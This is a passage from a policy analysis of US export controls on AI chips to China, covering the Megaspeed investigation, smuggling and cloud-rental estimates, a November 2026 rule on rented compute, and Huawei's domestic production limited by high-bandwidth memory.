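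These schemes depended on false information about the buyer or the place of use. A packager's record could identify the chips in a missing server but not show where the server went.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that operates data centers in Malaysia, is under criminal investigation, but prosecutors have announced no charges. According to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then began leading the investigation.

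The suspicion is based largely on a difference between two counts. Press investigations found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia's inspections found servers equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI therefore allowed for a range from none of them being diverted to all of them.

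The case became a political dispute about Nvidia in November 2026. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report on how the Commerce inquiry ended. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) separates the official record from the claims of unnamed officials. Those officials said that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. The staff declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

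That sequence does not establish that Nvidia's lawyer caused the pause. Agencies often pause their own work when prosecutors open a criminal case, and according to the joint statement, the transfer followed the June inspection. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that Democrats on two House committees have asked Commerce to provide records by 1 December that might settle the question.

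Gerut reported in mid-November that neither Nvidia, its co-founder Jensen Huang, nor Supermicro faced charges over the Megaspeed matter. Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer.

The dispute has exposed problems in cooperation between governments. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025 and learned only in June that BIS was interested in the same company. Singapore says it received little help from Supermicro, which says it answered every request. Investigators need records from several countries to trace a server, but most of the evidence about a package is in one factory.

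The November rule's new license requirement for Singapore and Malaysia lets BIS examine many buyers before a shipment. A smuggler could respond by using a buyer in a country where the sale needs no license, such as Japan.

### How much smuggling the cases represent

Epoch AI counted alleged diversions of chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s in 2024 and 2025. The allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine tenths of this total, so it would fall greatly if either allegation proved false or exaggerated.

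Epoch then tried to account for undetected smuggling. In one calculation, it took the alleged diversions, reduced the figure to allow for claims that might be wrong, and assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the total. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e. In another, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

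That is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000, mainly because Epoch assumed that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest and fastest chips. Both estimates build on one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, so they are not independent. CNAS (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

Trade statistics also suggest that smuggling through Malaysia alone was substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the average price in the Supermicro case, about $17,700 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100e. Differences in how the two countries record trade could explain part of the gap.

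### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies can rent advanced chips without bringing them into China. For example, a company can send its data and software to a data center in Malaysia and get the results back over the internet. In April 2026, Epoch AI described this as generally permitted, provided that the customer and its use of the chips did not fall under other restrictions. The January 2026 policy in the Federal Register required buyers of licensed H200s in China to screen remote users, but this requirement did not cover the much larger data centers elsewhere.

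ChinaTalk's least certain figure is its estimate that Chinese customers rent about 1 million H100e. It includes data centers built for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, plus an allowance for undiscovered rentals. The largest uncertainty is a cluster that the US company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The total is plausible given the size of the market. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100e were commercially available to rent worldwide, and Chinese customers would have needed about 11 percent of that.

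ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use these chips for large training runs, citing the delay in communicating over long distances. This objection is weak because processors mostly exchange data with each other inside the data center during training, so the distance to the customer matters little. China's limits on sending personal data abroad are probably a greater obstacle.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict the renting of computing power. It said its new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Under the rule, an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

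"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips that serve such companies. That equals 758 H200s or 222 of the newer B300s, which is about three of Nvidia's 72-processor racks. The B300 count uses Epoch AI's figure of 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives each chip a TPP of 54,000.

Dividing the chips among several buildings does not necessarily keep them under the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers count together if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads as one system. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1,350 times the limit in computing power, so they could keep using that amount without licenses only by spreading it over more than a thousand unconnected sites.

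The control also covers chips that a data center already owns. An operator that bought chips for local customers needs a license if it later provides more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies. Operators already above the limit on 19 November 2026 have until 17 February 2027 to get licenses. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable", so past customers and operators may dispute the bureau's position.

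The rule has important limits. Operators may be exempt for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, if they meet reporting and vetting conditions. This could matter greatly to ByteDance, whose main business depends on such a system. The license requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States appears to fall outside it. Operators can also evade the rule by hiding their customers, because BIS can enforce it only if it learns who is using the processors.

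The rule is too recent to know how much renting it will prevent. Packagers cannot help enforce it, because the chips and their destination may be legal until a Chinese customer logs in.

### Chips made and packaged in China

China can also make AI processors without a foreign foundry or packager. Huawei designs the chips, SMIC makes the dies and Chinese companies package them. BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei had probably produced its Ascend chips in violation of US rules. But SMIC and Chinese packagers can supply Huawei inside China without an approved packager's statement, and US officials have no practical way to stop the deliveries.

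Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's April total for all Chinese-designed chips. Huawei's output is still less than 4 percent of the computing power that Epoch expects Nvidia to ship that year, because Huawei's chips are slower and Nvidia makes about four times as many.

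Much of Huawei's earlier production used TSMC dies delivered through Sophgo. Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up its remaining foreign dies in 2026. After that, it has to rely on SMIC. SMIC's densest process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

SMIC probably has enough capacity to make Huawei's Ascend processors. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated its total capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month, and calculated that Ascend production would need at most 20,000. Huawei's current Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and roughly 140 of these dies fit on a wafer. Even if only 30 percent of them worked, 20,000 wafers a month would supply enough dies for about 5 million processors a year, more than three times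 Huawei's expected output.

Chinese packagers are also large. JCET and Tongfu ranked third and fourth in the world in 2024, with revenue of about $5 billion and $3.3 billion. Revenue is a poor guide to how many AI processors either can package, because most packages are simpler than an Ascend's, and there is no public figure for either company's monthly capacity for AI processors. According to Li, the expansion now includes specialist packagers and start-ups.

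Huawei needs this packaging capacity more than Nvidia does. It plans to quadruple the performance of its processors between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Epoch AI concludes that most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. A bad connection in a large package can waste several good dies and their memory, so low packaging yields could become a bigger problem for Huawei.

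### How memory limits Chinese production

The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the processors that each supply of memory could support:

| Processor and memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, with slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C, with stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, with Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
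| Ascend 950DT, with smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million processors use HBM made in China. Half of the 1.5 million use no HBM, which makes them less suitable for work that constantly reads from memory, such as producing a chatbot's answer word by word. Epoch expects that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's usable HBM supply in 2028 would raise that share to about 11 percent.

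Packaged products can also carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, and a transistor count does not catch them. The SemiAnalysis researchers Patel, Nishball and Xie reported in April 2025 that a Taiwanese chip-design company had SPIL package Samsung HBM beside a cheap 16-nanometre die, then shipped the product to China, where buyers could detach the memory. They called the shipments technically allowed, because the controls on HBM apply to memory sold separately and the package was too slow to exceed the limits for processors. A packager could truthfully attest to the low transistor count of such a product.

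The shortage of HBM also affects what a front company could gain from a foreign foundry. Ordinary 7-nanometre dies are now less valuable to Huawei than they were in 2024, because SMIC can supply enough of them. Dies made with TSMC's best processes would still help, since they could do more calculations per stack of scarce memory.

### What share the checkpoint could affect

Imported, smuggled and rented chips make up about 68 percent of ChinaTalk's total. Nearly all of them come from approved designers such as Nvidia, so a packager's count would not have kept them from Chinese users.

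The remaining 32 percent comes from Chinese designers, mostly Huawei, which accounts for about 701,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's figures of 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs imply a total of 1.9 million processor dies. TSMC delivered more than 2 million, so it could have supplied nearly all of these, although SMIC certainly made some. Up to a quarter of China's AI computing power may therefore come from dies that TSMC made for one customer. The presumption would have required a license for that order, but TSMC had shipped the dies before the rule existed.

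Other Chinese designers, including Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlun, supplied about 204,000 H100e, or 7 percent. Some Chinese designers used TSMC or Samsung until November 2026, while others relied on SMIC. Chips cleared by a packager's statement therefore make up at most 7 percent of the total in ChinaTalk's table, and probably much less.

These shares cover only the chips that China obtained. Nobody has measured the orders that the rule prevented. If the rule stopped one order as large as Sophgo's, its effect would be comparable to stopping all the smuggling in ChinaTalk's central estimate.

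### Whether closing one route raises costs

Stopping a foundry order still hurts buyers who can switch to another source, because they lose their cheapest option and each alternative has its own price, risks and limits. The effect may be small if switching is easy.

The foundry route was very cheap for Huawei. At the reported price of the Sophgo order, each TSMC die cost it around $170, or about $500 per H100e before memory, packaging and servers. Renting or smuggling Nvidia chips cannot replace this supply, because Huawei needs dies of its own design to sell its own processors. SMIC can make those dies, but its process is less mature than TSMC's. According to Epoch AI, Huawei probably cut the size of its dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres because large ones were more likely to be defective when made by SMIC.

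A company such as ByteDance, which mainly needs computing power, can switch to smuggled chips more easily. After the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, the Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in about three months. Epoch AI puts their computing power at 44,000 H100 equivalents. Legal H20 sales had averaged about that much per quarter, so smuggled chips may have replaced much of the lost raw processing speed. Some of that smuggling would have happened without the restriction, however.

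The risk of seizure and the lack of support are bigger drawbacks of switching to smuggled servers than the price. Nvidia does not service smuggled systems, and a data center with thousands of processors has frequent faults. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, but they still cost less per unit of peak speed than the H20, which buyers valued for its fast memory.

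Until November 2026, renting was the easiest alternative, which limited the effect of any control on chip shipments. If the new rule makes renting difficult, Chinese companies will be willing to pay more for every remaining source, including dies from a foreign foundry. A customer would then have more to gain from deceiving an approved packager or paying one to miscount.
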